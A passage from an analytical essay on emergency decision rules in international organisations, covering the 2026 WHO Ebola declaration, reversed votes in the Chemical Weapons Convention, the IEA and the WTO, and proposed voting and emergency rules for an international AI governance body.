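The epidemic then grew in the DRC as follows. The figures from June onwards come from *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*, *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*, and the WHO's outbreak reports, most recently *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

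| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in the DRC | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 8 | 80 suspected |
| 20 May | 51 | 139 suspected |
| 24 June | 1,000 | 254 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

The committee met again on 18 August. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that Tedros continued the emergency on its advice and issued new recommendations on 24 August. He continued it again after a third meeting on 17 November and updated the recommendations on 25 November. Each time he decided that the epidemic was not a "pandemic emergency", a higher alert level that governments had recently added to the Regulations.

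The first recommendations should have lapsed on 22 August, and the second on 24 November. Unless Tedros extended them separately, each set expired a day or two before he replaced it. The gaps made no practical difference because the recommendations were only advice, but similar gaps in binding measures could have let states reopen a closed route or resume a suspended activity.

### What two days were worth

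Calling the committee first would probably have delayed the declaration only slightly. The first Emergency Committee, in 2009, met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. In 2026 the committee met two days after the declaration. Acting alone also let Tedros publish advice five days before the formal recommendations.

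Between 24 June and 26 August, confirmed cases doubled about every 25 days. At that rate, an epidemic grows by about 6 percent in two days and 15 percent in five. But at least 15 days passed between the first unexplained deaths in April and the laboratory result, long enough for growth of about 50 percent. The virus may have been circulating for longer, and early growth may have been faster than it was in the summer. Most of the delay came before the Director-General had anything to decide.

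Detection was hard for reasons that no decision rule could remove. According to the temporary recommendations, GeneXpert, a widely used rapid testing system, cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. Fighting in Ituri had also displaced more than 100,000 people in the two months before the declaration.

The earlier Ebola outbreak in the same region illustrates the limited value of a fast declaration. The declaration for that outbreak came after 350 days, and about 2,290 people died. In 2026 the declaration came after two days, but the epidemic had killed 2.7 times as many people by 2 December. Health workers had an effective vaccine in 2018 but none in 2026, which probably made a far larger difference than declaring the emergency 348 days sooner.

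The declaration of the 2026 emergency covered Uganda and the DRC from the same day, but Uganda had only 20 confirmed cases and declared its outbreak over on 27 August. Its outbreak began with a few imported cases, in an area without war. Uganda also acted quickly, postponing the Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw two million people. In the DRC, responders were following up only 79 to 84 percent of patients' contacts each week in the autumn, against a target of 95 percent. The WHO also found that 452 of 720 recent deaths had occurred outside treatment centres.

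The early declaration may still have helped Uganda and other neighbours prepare, though nobody can observe what would have happened without it. IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026) announced that it also began the countdown for the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of such a declaration. The 100 days ended on 25 August, but in late November the committee was still calling for faster trials of candidate vaccines and treatments, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

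### Travel bans against advice

The declaration of 17 May advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade. It warned that such measures push people towards unmonitored crossings and make it harder to get staff and supplies to the outbreak. The recommendations of 22 May were milder, stating only that flight suspensions and refusals of entry were not recommended "at the time".

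The United States barred travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan within days, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026). Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the three countries for 90 days and linked the measure to the football World Cup. The WHO had not recorded the virus in South Sudan as of 22 May. The American government also arranged to build a quarantine centre for its citizens on a Kenyan military base, with no role for Kenya's health authorities, but a Kenyan court suspended the plan.

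Völkerrechtsblog argues that blanket bans of this kind risk violating Article 43 because they target people by nationality or residence when they could target them by exposure. The argument is strong for Canada, a WHO member, but it is less certain how far the Regulations still bind the United States after its withdrawal. Völkerrechtsblog also overstates the WHO's authority when it says states must revise or remove measures the WHO finds unjustified. Under Article 43, the WHO can only ask a state to reconsider.

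A government can defend a ban by arguing that delaying a disease's arrival has some value. Völkerrechtsblog cites research finding that restrictions delay spread, but only briefly and only alongside measures such as testing and contact tracing. A country with working hospitals gains little from delaying Ebola, which spreads through close contact with sick people.

The bans could also weaken the Director-General's power in the next emergency. Tedros could act within two days because the DRC and Uganda agreed, and he thanked both for their frankness. Both countries then lost travel and trade. A government that has seen this has a reason to report later or to dispute the next declaration, which would send the case to the committee. Duck of Minerva's *Pull the alarm* (2020) notes that a declaration may also put pressure on a government that withholds information. Whether that pressure outweighs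 the fear of bans will depend on how much the country relies on trade and tourism.

### Money after the declaration

A PHEIC does not oblige any government to pay. By 20 May Tedros had released $3.9 million from the WHO's emergency fund, far less than a months-long response in a war zone costs. The European Union gave €15 million in humanitarian funding and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies, but Völkerrechtsblog reports that coordinators in the field still lacked what they needed.

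Cuts made before the epidemic may have done more harm than slow payments after it. The United States had cancelled about 80 percent of the global health awards made by its aid agency, USAID. Völkerrechtsblog links this to the loss of thousands of community health workers who used to notice unusual deaths, and reports that American officials learned of the outbreak only after it had crossed a border. We cannot tell how much earlier those workers would have raised the alarm, but their loss suggests that a state can weaken an emergency power by cutting off the information the official relies on, without changing the rule that grants the power.

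### The 2024 amendments

Governments adopted amendments to the Regulations by consensus on 1 June 2024, after talks that had come close to collapse. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for every state that had not rejected them by 19 July. Four states had until March 2026 to decide because they had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the periods for rejection and entry into force.

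The most prominent change is the "pandemic emergency". A PHEIC reaches this level if a communicable disease meets four conditions:

- It has spread widely within and between several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

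The Director-General also decides whether to declare a pandemic emergency, by the same procedure. The new level carries few powers of its own. The articles on recommendations and on access to vaccines and medicines apply to any PHEIC, "including a pandemic emergency", so a declaration at the higher level is mainly a stronger signal. The change also does little to address the committee's complaint in January 2020 that the choice between an alarm and no alarm was too crude for an uncertain early stage. Governments responded by adding a level above the existing alarm instead of one below it.

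A smaller change may help more with speed. If a government refuses the WHO's offer to help assess an outbreak, the WHO "should" now share what it knows with other states when the risk is large enough. The previous wording was "may".

Several governments had reservations about the amendments from the start. Health Policy Watch's *The world has won* reported that Slovakia dissociated itself from the resolution, while Russia and Argentina reserved the right to decide whether to apply the amendments. The United States formally rejected them in July 2025, citing sovereignty, and Italy and Israel also rejected them. States were therefore under different versions of the Regulations when Tedros declared the Ebola emergency. This did not affect his authority, because both versions leave the final decision to the Director-General.

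### The American withdrawal

President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO on 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, less than four months before the Ebola declaration. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, so the United States relied on a right to leave with a year's notice that Congress had reserved when the country joined in 1948. Trump had also begun a withdrawal in 2020, which his successor cancelled.

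His order cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, the political influence of other members, and payments he considered unfair. None of these complaints was about the WHO ordering the United States to do something. A state can therefore leave a body that cannot command it, for reasons largely unrelated to the decision rule.

The American departure removed the WHO's largest contributor. Members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than originally proposed, and Völkerrechtsblog reports that the WHO has had to cut programmes in places including the DRC and Uganda. Germany, now the largest donor, has also reduced its contributions. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave too, so the American departure may have made it easier for like-minded governments to follow.

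### The official's incentives

The Director-General suffers little of the harm from an epidemic or a needless border closure, but he takes the blame. The earlier formula for when to act also applies to him if we replace damage with blame. If he expects three times as much blame for a false alarm as for missing a real danger, he will wait until the danger is 75 percent likely. If he expects the reverse, he will act at 25 percent. Either threshold may differ from the one that would be best for the world.

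The record partly fits this account. Margaret Chan declared H1N1 an emergency within a week in 2009, and critics accused the WHO of spreading unnecessary fear. In 2014, she took five months to act on Ebola. After heavy criticism of that delay, the WHO declared Zika an emergency while the science was still uncertain. But despite the same criticism, the committee declined three times to recommend an Ebola declaration in 2018 and 2019. Blame may influence a Director-General more than it influences little-known experts.

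The WHO also has reason to be cautious because it depends on the affected state for visas, data and local staff, and a government that resents a declaration can withhold them. In internal papers from June 2014, which the Associated Press published the next year, WHO staff warned that the West African governments might see a declaration as a hostile act. This obstacle was absent in 2026 because the DRC and Uganda supported the decision. The WHO has not yet used the fast route when a government wanted to hide an outbreak.

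The prospect of re-election might also affect how readily a Director-General declares an emergency. The World Health Assembly elects the Director-General for five years and may reappoint them once. Tedros overruled his committee in 2022 and acted before it met in 2026, both times after winning his final term. That would suggest giving such an official a single long term. Chan's record is evidence against this, since she made the quick declaration in her first term and the slow one in her second.

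The committee offers some protection from blame, because an official who follows expert advice can share responsibility for a mistake. This may explain why Directors-General consulted it for so long before acting, even where the Regulations arguably did not require them to. If Tedros's early declaration had proved a false alarm, he could not have shared the blame with a committee. Eight of 13 samples had tested positive, which made that risk easier to take than it would have been if the disease had been in more doubt.

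### Whether the power lasts because it does not bind

Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning predicts that states will let an official decide alone only where they do not expect the decisions to hurt them much. The history of the Regulations supports this. While negotiating the 2024 amendments, governments considered a proposal to delete the word "non-binding" from the definition of a recommendation. They kept the word and left the Director-General's power to declare emergencies intact. *What's the ideal World Health Organization* similarly argues that the WHO should not seek powers that states do not want to give it.

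Non-binding advice justifies earlier action by the official only if governments can tell good advice from bad. Suppose that a full response does 8 units of harm if the danger is not real and prevents 12 units if it is, so that acting is worthwhile when the probability of real danger exceeds 40 percent. If states follow half of all advice at random, both figures fall by half and the threshold stays at 40 percent. But if they follow three quarters of sound advice and only a quarter of unsound advice, the figures become 2 and 9, and the threshold falls to 18 percent. The travel bans of 2026 suggest that governments do not always make this distinction, since some responded to the alarm and ignored the advice that came with it.

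Calling the advice non-binding also understates its effect. Völkerrechtsblog describes research from the COVID-19 period in which governments cited the PHEIC in emergency decrees and courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful. A declaration can thus help a government that already wants to act, but it does not compel one that doesn't. This may largely explain why most states accept the arrangement. It also makes the power least effective when the danger is a government's own inaction.

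The head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, can now also declare a "public health emergency of continental security". *From PHEIC to PHECs* presents this power as a way for Africa to rely less on the WHO's committees. Africa CDC used it for mpox on 13 August 2024, a day before the WHO made its own declaration. If two officials erred independently and each missed 20 percent of real emergencies, both would miss only 4 percent. But if each raised a false alarm in 10 percent of harmless cases, at least one would do so in 19 percent. In practice, both officials depend on the same laboratories and governments for evidence, so a second official adds less protection against late detection than against one person's reluctance to act.

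## Rules that let action proceed unless members stop it

The WHO's Director-General can issue advice alone because governments are free to ignore it. Binding action can be nearly as fast under a reversed vote, in which the action starts without a vote and members who object must find enough votes to stop it.

Suppose six members of a ten-member body want an inspection and four oppose it, and decisions require three quarters of all members, or eight votes. If the inspection needs eight votes to be approved, it doesn't happen, because its supporters are two votes short. But if it goes ahead unless eight members vote to stop it, the inspectors go, because the opponents are four votes short.

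| Members in favour, out of 10 | Eight votes needed to approve | Eight votes needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | No action | No action |
| 3 to 7 | No action | Action |
| 8 to 10 | Action | Action |

In a ten-member body, a rule that requires six votes to approve action and a rule that requires six votes to stop it would give different results only when members split five to five. With a higher threshold, neither side reaches it as often, so the choice between the two rules matters more.

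If each member independently has a 70 percent chance of supporting a measure, the earlier formula for how often a proposal passes gives it a 38 percent chance of going ahead when eight members must approve it and a 99.8 percent chance when eight must vote to stop it. If each member's chance of support is 30 percent, the figures are 0.2 percent and 62 percent. A reversed vote therefore prevents most missed alarms, but it also lets through many measures that most members oppose. Members who abstain or miss the meeting also help the measure, because stopping it takes eight votes however many attend.

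### Inspections that nobody has demanded

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives every member the right to demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. Under Article IX, the member sends its request simultaneously to the 41-member Executive Council and to the Director-General of the organisation that carries out the treaty. The Director-General checks that the request is in order, starts preparations, and must notify the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of all the Council's members vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

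Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, so 11 members can keep it going by not voting. The accuser and the accused may not take part, so the accused government cannot vote to block the inspection. If both sit on the Council, nine of the other 39 members are enough to keep the inspection going.

The suspected state may shield sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons and propose alternatives to full access. Under the treaty's verification annex, it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive before letting them into the site, which may be long enough to remove small quantities of banned chemicals. Afterwards the Council examines whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether that state should pay some of the costs.

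The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests uses the opposite rule. An inspection needs the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council, so 22 members can block it. The treaty has never entered into force, so there is no record for comparing the two rules.

Challenge inspections also have no track record, because no government has ever requested one. The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of breaking the convention but has not requested an inspection of either. In 2021, 45 governments used a milder procedure in the same article to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. That procedure gives a state ten days to answer. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal intelligence, and it risks a demand to inspect its own sites. An inspection that finds nothing would also help to clear the suspected state.

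The possibility of an inspection may still deter cheating, and we cannot measure that effect by counting inspections. But the reversed vote shortens only the decision stage and does not help if no government is willing to start the procedure. Each year without a request probably makes the first request a more hostile act.

### Oil-sharing and the seven percent trigger

The International Energy Agency (IEA), a body of oil-importing countries unrelated to the IAEA, has a procedure that no government needs to start. The agency was founded in 1974, after Arab producers had cut oil supplies. According to its official history, the industrial countries had been unable to respond together because the existing arrangements required unanimity. The founders therefore let the agency's staff trigger the new system by making a finding of fact.

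Under the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1975), published in the Dutch government's treaty series, the *Tractatenblad*, emergency oil measures take effect unless the Governing Board stops or changes them. If the staff find that member countries as a group have lost, or can expect to lose, at least 7 percent of their normal oil supply, a committee must meet within 48 hours to check the data. It then has 48 hours to report to the Board, which must meet within 48 hours of receiving the report. The Board has 48 hours after that to stop or change the measures. If it does neither, members must carry them out within 15 days. Each country must cut its consumption by 7 percent, or by 10 percent if the shortfall reaches 12 percent, and countries with more than their share of oil must supply the others. According to the official history, the longest possible delay is 24 days.

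Stopping the measures is difficult. Under the voting weights of 2018, when the treaty listed 29 members, it required the votes of 22 countries that together held 60 percent of a second set of votes, weighted partly by oil consumption. Any eight countries, whatever their size, could therefore keep the measures going. So could the United States, Japan, Germany and France together. When only one country was short of oil, releasing the others from their duty to help it required the votes of 26 countries. If the Board stopped the measures, an ordinary majority could start them again.

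The treaty has no formal penalties, but a country's entitlement to oil is calculated as if it had held the required reserves and cut its consumption. A country that has done neither gets no extra oil to cover the shortfall, so members have a reason to comply even when outvoted.

The agency has never activated the system. Paterson and Fleming (2021), in *The International Energy Agency*, report that no disruption had reached the 7 percent threshold by then. Smaller losses between 1979 and 1981 did serious economic damage, but the threshold kept them from triggering the system. The trigger was also less automatic than it looked, because the staff had to judge which kind of loss they were facing. In 1980 the agency's head, Ulf Lantzke, told members that the trigger covered losses from war, embargoes and natural disasters, but not from strikes, ordinary market movements or interruptions that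 would soon end.

In 1984 the members added a more flexible arrangement that has no 7 percent test and depends on governments agreeing what to do. They have since jointly released oil from their reserves six times: in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022, and in 2026.

The 2026 release is the best test of whether IEA members needed the automatic trigger. War in the Middle East began on 28 February and soon cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their previous level. On 11 March, after an extraordinary meeting the day before, the IEA (2026) announced that its 32 members had unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels, the most ever. Governments decided within 11 days of the war's start, under the strictest voting rule, in less than half the time the automatic procedure could have taken.

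The shortfall may well have been large enough to activate the trigger. About 20 million barrels a day passed through the strait in 2025, out of world consumption of a little over 100 million. If exporters had rerouted half of the lost oil, the world would still have been short by more than 8 percent. The IEA did not mention the trigger in its announcement. One likely reason is that governments find it much easier to sell reserves than to order their citizens to use less fuel or to send oil abroad. An automatic rule that imposes a harsh measure gives members a strong incentive to agree on a milder one first, so the trigger may have helped even though no one used it.

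Members could also decide quickly because they had prepared. They already had to hold reserves equal to 90 days of net imports. The OECD's *Partnership of International Organisations for Effective International Rulemaking* dates the first test of the sharing system to 1976. By 15 March, members had committed about 412 million barrels, according to the IEA (2026).

Delivery was slower. Asian and Pacific members could start at once, but oil from Europe and the Americas was due only from the end of March. On 7 October, with diesel prices at record highs in many markets, the agency agreed to speed up the release (Abnett and Hansen, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*, 2026). About 330 million barrels had reached the market by mid-October, and members planned to release about 100 million more (Xinhua, *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*, 2026). The oil delivered by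 then averaged 1.5 million barrels a day over seven months. The IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) puts the total lost from Middle Eastern producers at more than 1.3 billion barrels, so even the full release would replace no more than a third of it. A faster voting rule would have made little difference to the delivery rate or the share replaced.

### Trade rulings and the judges who make them

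The WTO has used its reversed vote routinely. Under its predecessor, the GATT, a ruling in a trade dispute took effect only by consensus, so the losing government could block it. Since 1995 a ruling has taken effect unless every member present agrees to reject it. The winning government would have to agree too, and members have never rejected a ruling this way.

The procedure depended on an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal. Members appoint these judges by ordinary consensus. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. In December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear new appeals. Members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can now block a ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body that has no judges. Governments have done so more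 than 20 times.

The reversed vote still works as its designers intended, but the United States found another decision in the same procedure that one member could block, the appointment of judges. The GATT's weaker rule may even have protected the system, because a government that could reject a single ruling had less reason to disable the court. This is hard to prove, since the United States had specific legal grievances and might have acted on them anyway. A safer design would let judges stay until members agree on successors, so that the court could keep operating during a deadlock over appointments.

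To keep binding appeals, more than 50 members, including China and the countries of the European Union, have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. The United States, whose objections disabled the original appeals system, has not joined, so the agreement does not bind it.

### A threshold that falls with time

The founders of the satellite consortium Intelsat limited delay while still requiring votes in favor of action. The United States needed 12.5 percent of the votes from other members, but only 8.5 percent after 60 days. It began with 61 percent of the votes, and western Europe with 30.5. The founders set the lower threshold to match the remaining 8.5 percent, held by Canada, Australia and Japan, so the support of those three would be enough without western Europe's.

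The Americans could insist on such terms because they were able to build the system alone, though Forethought notes that they gave up some control because an international organisation would look better. It is unclear whether the lower figure ever decided a vote. The whole arrangement lasted until 1973, when a permanent agreement replaced it with a two-thirds requirement and capped any member's votes at 40 percent. The other members had accepted American dominance only temporarily, to get the system started.

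A falling threshold is more cautious than a reversed vote because some members must still actively support the action. It works best when the waiting period is short compared with the time the danger takes to double. During a 60-day wait, a danger that doubles every 90 days grows by about 59 percent, while one that doubles every 10 days becomes 64 times as large.

### Expiry dates and the reverse veto

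The rule for ending a measure matters as much as the rule for starting it. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 without an end date. Lifting them required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto, and most stayed in force until May 2003 despite growing opposition from other members. The lawyer David Caron called this power to keep a measure in force the "reverse veto".

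The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same power deliberately. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue the suspension won only four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned a month after the complaint. Russia and China refused to recognise them. In 2026 they vetoed an extension of the expert panel, which, unlike the sanctions, needed a positive vote to continue. As at the WTO, the reversed vote produced a binding result, but its opponents then blocked a body that supported it.

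An expiry date gives the advantage back to those who want a measure to end, because the measure lapses unless members renew it. It also reduces the cost of a false alarm. In the earlier example of sealing off a province, a false alarm costs $2 billion and a missed alarm $18 billion. Suppose the $2 billion is the cost of a year's closure. A needless closure that lapses after three months then costs only $0.5 billion, and the minimum probability of danger that justifies acting falls from 10 percent to 0.5/18.5, or about 3 percent.

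This assumes that members will renew a closure that is still needed. Suppose that a real outbreak takes six months to control and that ending the closure after three months loses half the benefit. If the danger has a 50% chance of being real, a closure without an expiry date has an expected net benefit of $8 billion. With an expiry date, the expected net benefit is $8.75 billion if members are sure to renew when needed, but $4.25 billion if one member is sure to veto renewal. The expiry date is therefore worth having only if the chance of such a veto is below one in six.

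The result changes when the evidence is weak. At a 10 percent probability of danger, the closure without an expiry date breaks even, while the temporary closure is worth $0.45 billion even if a veto is certain. An expiry date works well for an early precaution but becomes a disadvantage as the evidence of danger grows.

A permanent member of the Security Council can end a mandate by vetoing its renewal. In 2015 the Council set up a team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, called the investigation flawed and vetoed its renewal, and the team's mandate ended that November. If the mandate had had no expiry date, Russia could not have ended it alone. But Russia had voted to create the team, and might not have done so without a way to stop it.

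The oil-sharing agreement avoids this problem by ending measures when conditions change instead of on a fixed date. When the staff find that the shortfall has fallen below the threshold, the measures stop unless the Board votes by a special majority to continue them. A single member can neither prolong the measures nor end them early. This works only if officials can measure the danger, and an oil shortfall is easier to measure than a suspected weapons programme.

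### Do emergency powers persist?

In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen describes how the exceptional powers that international bodies claim in a crisis can become permanent, a process he calls a ratchet. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the WHO advised travellers to avoid particular places without clear legal authority. Two years later, governments revised the International Health Regulations to let it issue emergency recommendations. Similarly, during Europe's debt crisis, eurozone governments created a temporary rescue fund in 2010 and a permanent one in 2012.

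But Kreuder-Sonnen's six cases, from the WHO, the Security Council and the European Union, include some in which emergency powers were rolled back and others in which they became entrenched. He argues that the outcome depends on whether a power's defenders or its critics argue more convincingly about whether it is proportionate. Accusations that the WHO had overreacted to H1N1 influenza in 2009 made it more cautious. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that Europe's enforcement of the Security Council's list of terrorism suspects violated basic rights, and the next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list.

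Keeping emergency powers after a crisis is not always an abuse. Governments negotiated the Regulations of 2005 and could have left the new powers out, so the WHO kept its authority partly because its members had found it useful. Kreuder-Sonnen also studied bodies that had already expanded their authority, so those cases cannot show how often emergency powers persist in general. The IMF has apparently never used its emergency clause, and the IEA's six oil releases gave its staff no new power over members' reserves.

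If Kreuder-Sonnen is right that justification matters more than formal design, an expiry date will not by itself prevent a ratchet. It does require a power's defenders to justify it again at a fixed time, but this is a weak check if the official who holds the power also decides whether to renew it, as with the WHO's polio recommendations. A members' vote on renewal is a stronger check if no single member can block it.

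## Decision rules proposed for an international AI body

No international body can yet order a government or company to stop training or releasing an AI model, but several groups have drafted decision rules for one that could. Their proposals borrow features from older organisations, including vetoes, weighted votes and an official whose emergency measures lapse unless members renew them.

### What the body would decide and how fast

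The most urgent decision would be whether to pause a training run. Training a model takes weeks or months of calculations on thousands of specialised chips, and a pause does little good once the run has ended. An order to inspect a suspected site must come within hours or days, before anyone can move the chips or delete the records. Changing a compute limit, which caps the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model, can usually wait a few months. Admitting a new member can take a year without much harm, unless the applicant is close to building something dangerous.

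Even the slower deadlines are tight by the standards of international organisations. When the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test launched, the most advanced models scored under 1 percent in environments that humans can solve, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). A high score is not a danger in itself, but the change took about eight months, while the fastest adjustment under the Montreal Protocol took 13 months.

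Compute limits also go out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after 13 months a developer could do with 100 calculations what used to take about 330. A body that meets once a year could allow for this by adopting limits that fall on a schedule, but sudden improvements are harder to plan for. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. Sudden improvements of this kind are the main argument for letting an official change the limits immediately.

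### A council of two or a council of fifteen

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. They want a halt, possibly lasting decades, in progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their proposed agreement would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval.

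An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Either country could also veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate the monitoring. In a council of two, consensus is no stricter than majority rule, since a majority requires both votes. Consensus becomes stricter than majority rule if the council grows, because each new member gains a veto. By the earlier formula, a proposal that each member is 90 percent likely to support passes by consensus 81 percent of the time with two members and 59 percent with five.

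Other states could join the agreement but would have no vote on the council. They could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them, while the United States and China could amend the agreement between themselves with immediate effect. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by citing where the technology is located and arguing that a body responds fastest when few parties have to agree. MIRI's *Summary* describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of these two countries.

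The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries a closely related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with much of the same wording but a very different council. The council has 15 members with one vote each: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by all the parties. Most decisions take a simple majority, but appointing or dismissing the Director-General takes two thirds. Under *Article IV*, exempting an activity, such as medical AI, from the training limits also takes two thirds.

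If each member is 70 percent likely to support a measure, and members decide independently, a 15-member council voting by majority adopts it 95 percent of the time. Two governments that must both agree adopt it 49 percent of the time. But the council could outvote the United States and China together, and a treaty on advanced AI is worth little without them. According to the annotations to the book's treaty, states may be unwilling to give an organisation so much authority, and an agreement between two leading countries is an alternative.

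The larger council gains new powers more slowly. Under Article XIV of the book's treaty, every party must accept an amendment. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so a single government can still stop it. The MIRI agreement has the opposite weakness, because two governments can rewrite the obligations of all the others in a day.

### Fifty-two percent for the United States

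Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project in which member governments would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. They would ban the training of the most advanced models outside the project. Forethought labels the proposal work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

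Forethought bases its design on Intelsat and, as in Intelsat, would allocate votes by equity. The United States would hold 52 percent. Eight other founders (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that do not train advanced models without permission, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. China could buy equity but would not be a founder.

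The United States could decide ordinary matters alone, and these appear to include changes to the compute limit. Major decisions, which include releasing a model, excluding an applicant for membership and enforcing the rules, would need two thirds of the votes. The nine founders together would hold 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else if they all agree.

The two-thirds rule might not stop the United States from releasing a model by itself, because companies may buy equity but get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting equity counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring two thirds of the founders to agree, and this double majority lets any four founders block a major decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits the second requirement. In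 a real negotiation, the smaller founders would want it restored, since without it their votes might never affect the outcome.

Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to secure American participation and as a way to make decisions faster. It concedes that China would be less likely to join such a project than one led by the United Nations, and that China's absence could lead to racing or conflict.

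### An emergency committee for AI

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report written mainly at Chinese institutions with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, sets out a plan centred on the United Nations. According to the report, international rule-making usually takes years, while AI changes within months or even weeks. For emergencies, it proposes that governments be able to act together quickly to suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze financial flows. It cites the WHO's Emergency Committee as its precedent.

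That committee is a poor match for the task because its advice is not binding. An AI committee with the same powers could help raise an alarm within days but could not halt a deployment. The appendix that lists these measures does not specify who would order a halt, by what majority or how soon. It also recommends consensus-based decisions in general, which could give every participating government a veto unless emergencies had a separate rule.

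### Whether a veto can end an emergency measure early

The MIRI agreement and the book's treaty both give their Director-General emergency power to change the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless it is extended. Under the MIRI agreement, an extension needs the approval of both the United States and China. Under the book's treaty, the council tries to reach consensus on an extension and, if it can't do so within 24 hours, decides by a majority of the members voting.

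The MIRI agreement leaves it unclear whether the United States or China could end an emergency measure before its 30 days are over. Article III gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, with no exception for emergencies. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". But the emergency clause provides that changes "remain in effect for thirty days" and mentions the veto only in connection with what happens afterwards. A note on amendments also describes quick technical changes as subject to "slower review", which suggests that the veto comes later. MIRI's summary gives the duration as "up to thirty days", which fits either reading.

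If the veto applies from the start, an emergency measure lasts only as long as neither government objects. The government most likely to object is the one whose companies the measure restricts, so the emergency power would be weakest against the two countries that lead in AI. If the veto has to wait, neither government can end a measure during its first 30 days, but each may then hesitate to sign. The drafters could settle the question with one sentence, preferably before an emergency.

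The Director-General's job is fairly secure in either case. The council can dismiss the Director-General only if both governments agree, although either government could refuse a second four-year term. The emergency clause does not stop the Director-General from reissuing the same change on day 31. A determined official might do this, and the expiry date would then protect members much less than it appears to.

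### Inspecting a member with a veto

Under the MIRI agreement, a council member can block an inspection of its own territory, because Article X requires the council's consensus for a challenge inspection and no clause excludes the suspected state from the decision. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but leave out its rules that an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes against it and that the accused government may not take part in that vote.

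Inspectors working at declared data centres would narrow the gap. A training run above 10²² calculations would need written approval from the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. But challenge inspections are for undeclared sites, which a state would most want to protect with a veto. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a hidden data centre with about 10,000 advanced chips. They expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be much harder to find, but the agreement requires monitoring of any cluster with the capacity of more than 16 advanced chips.

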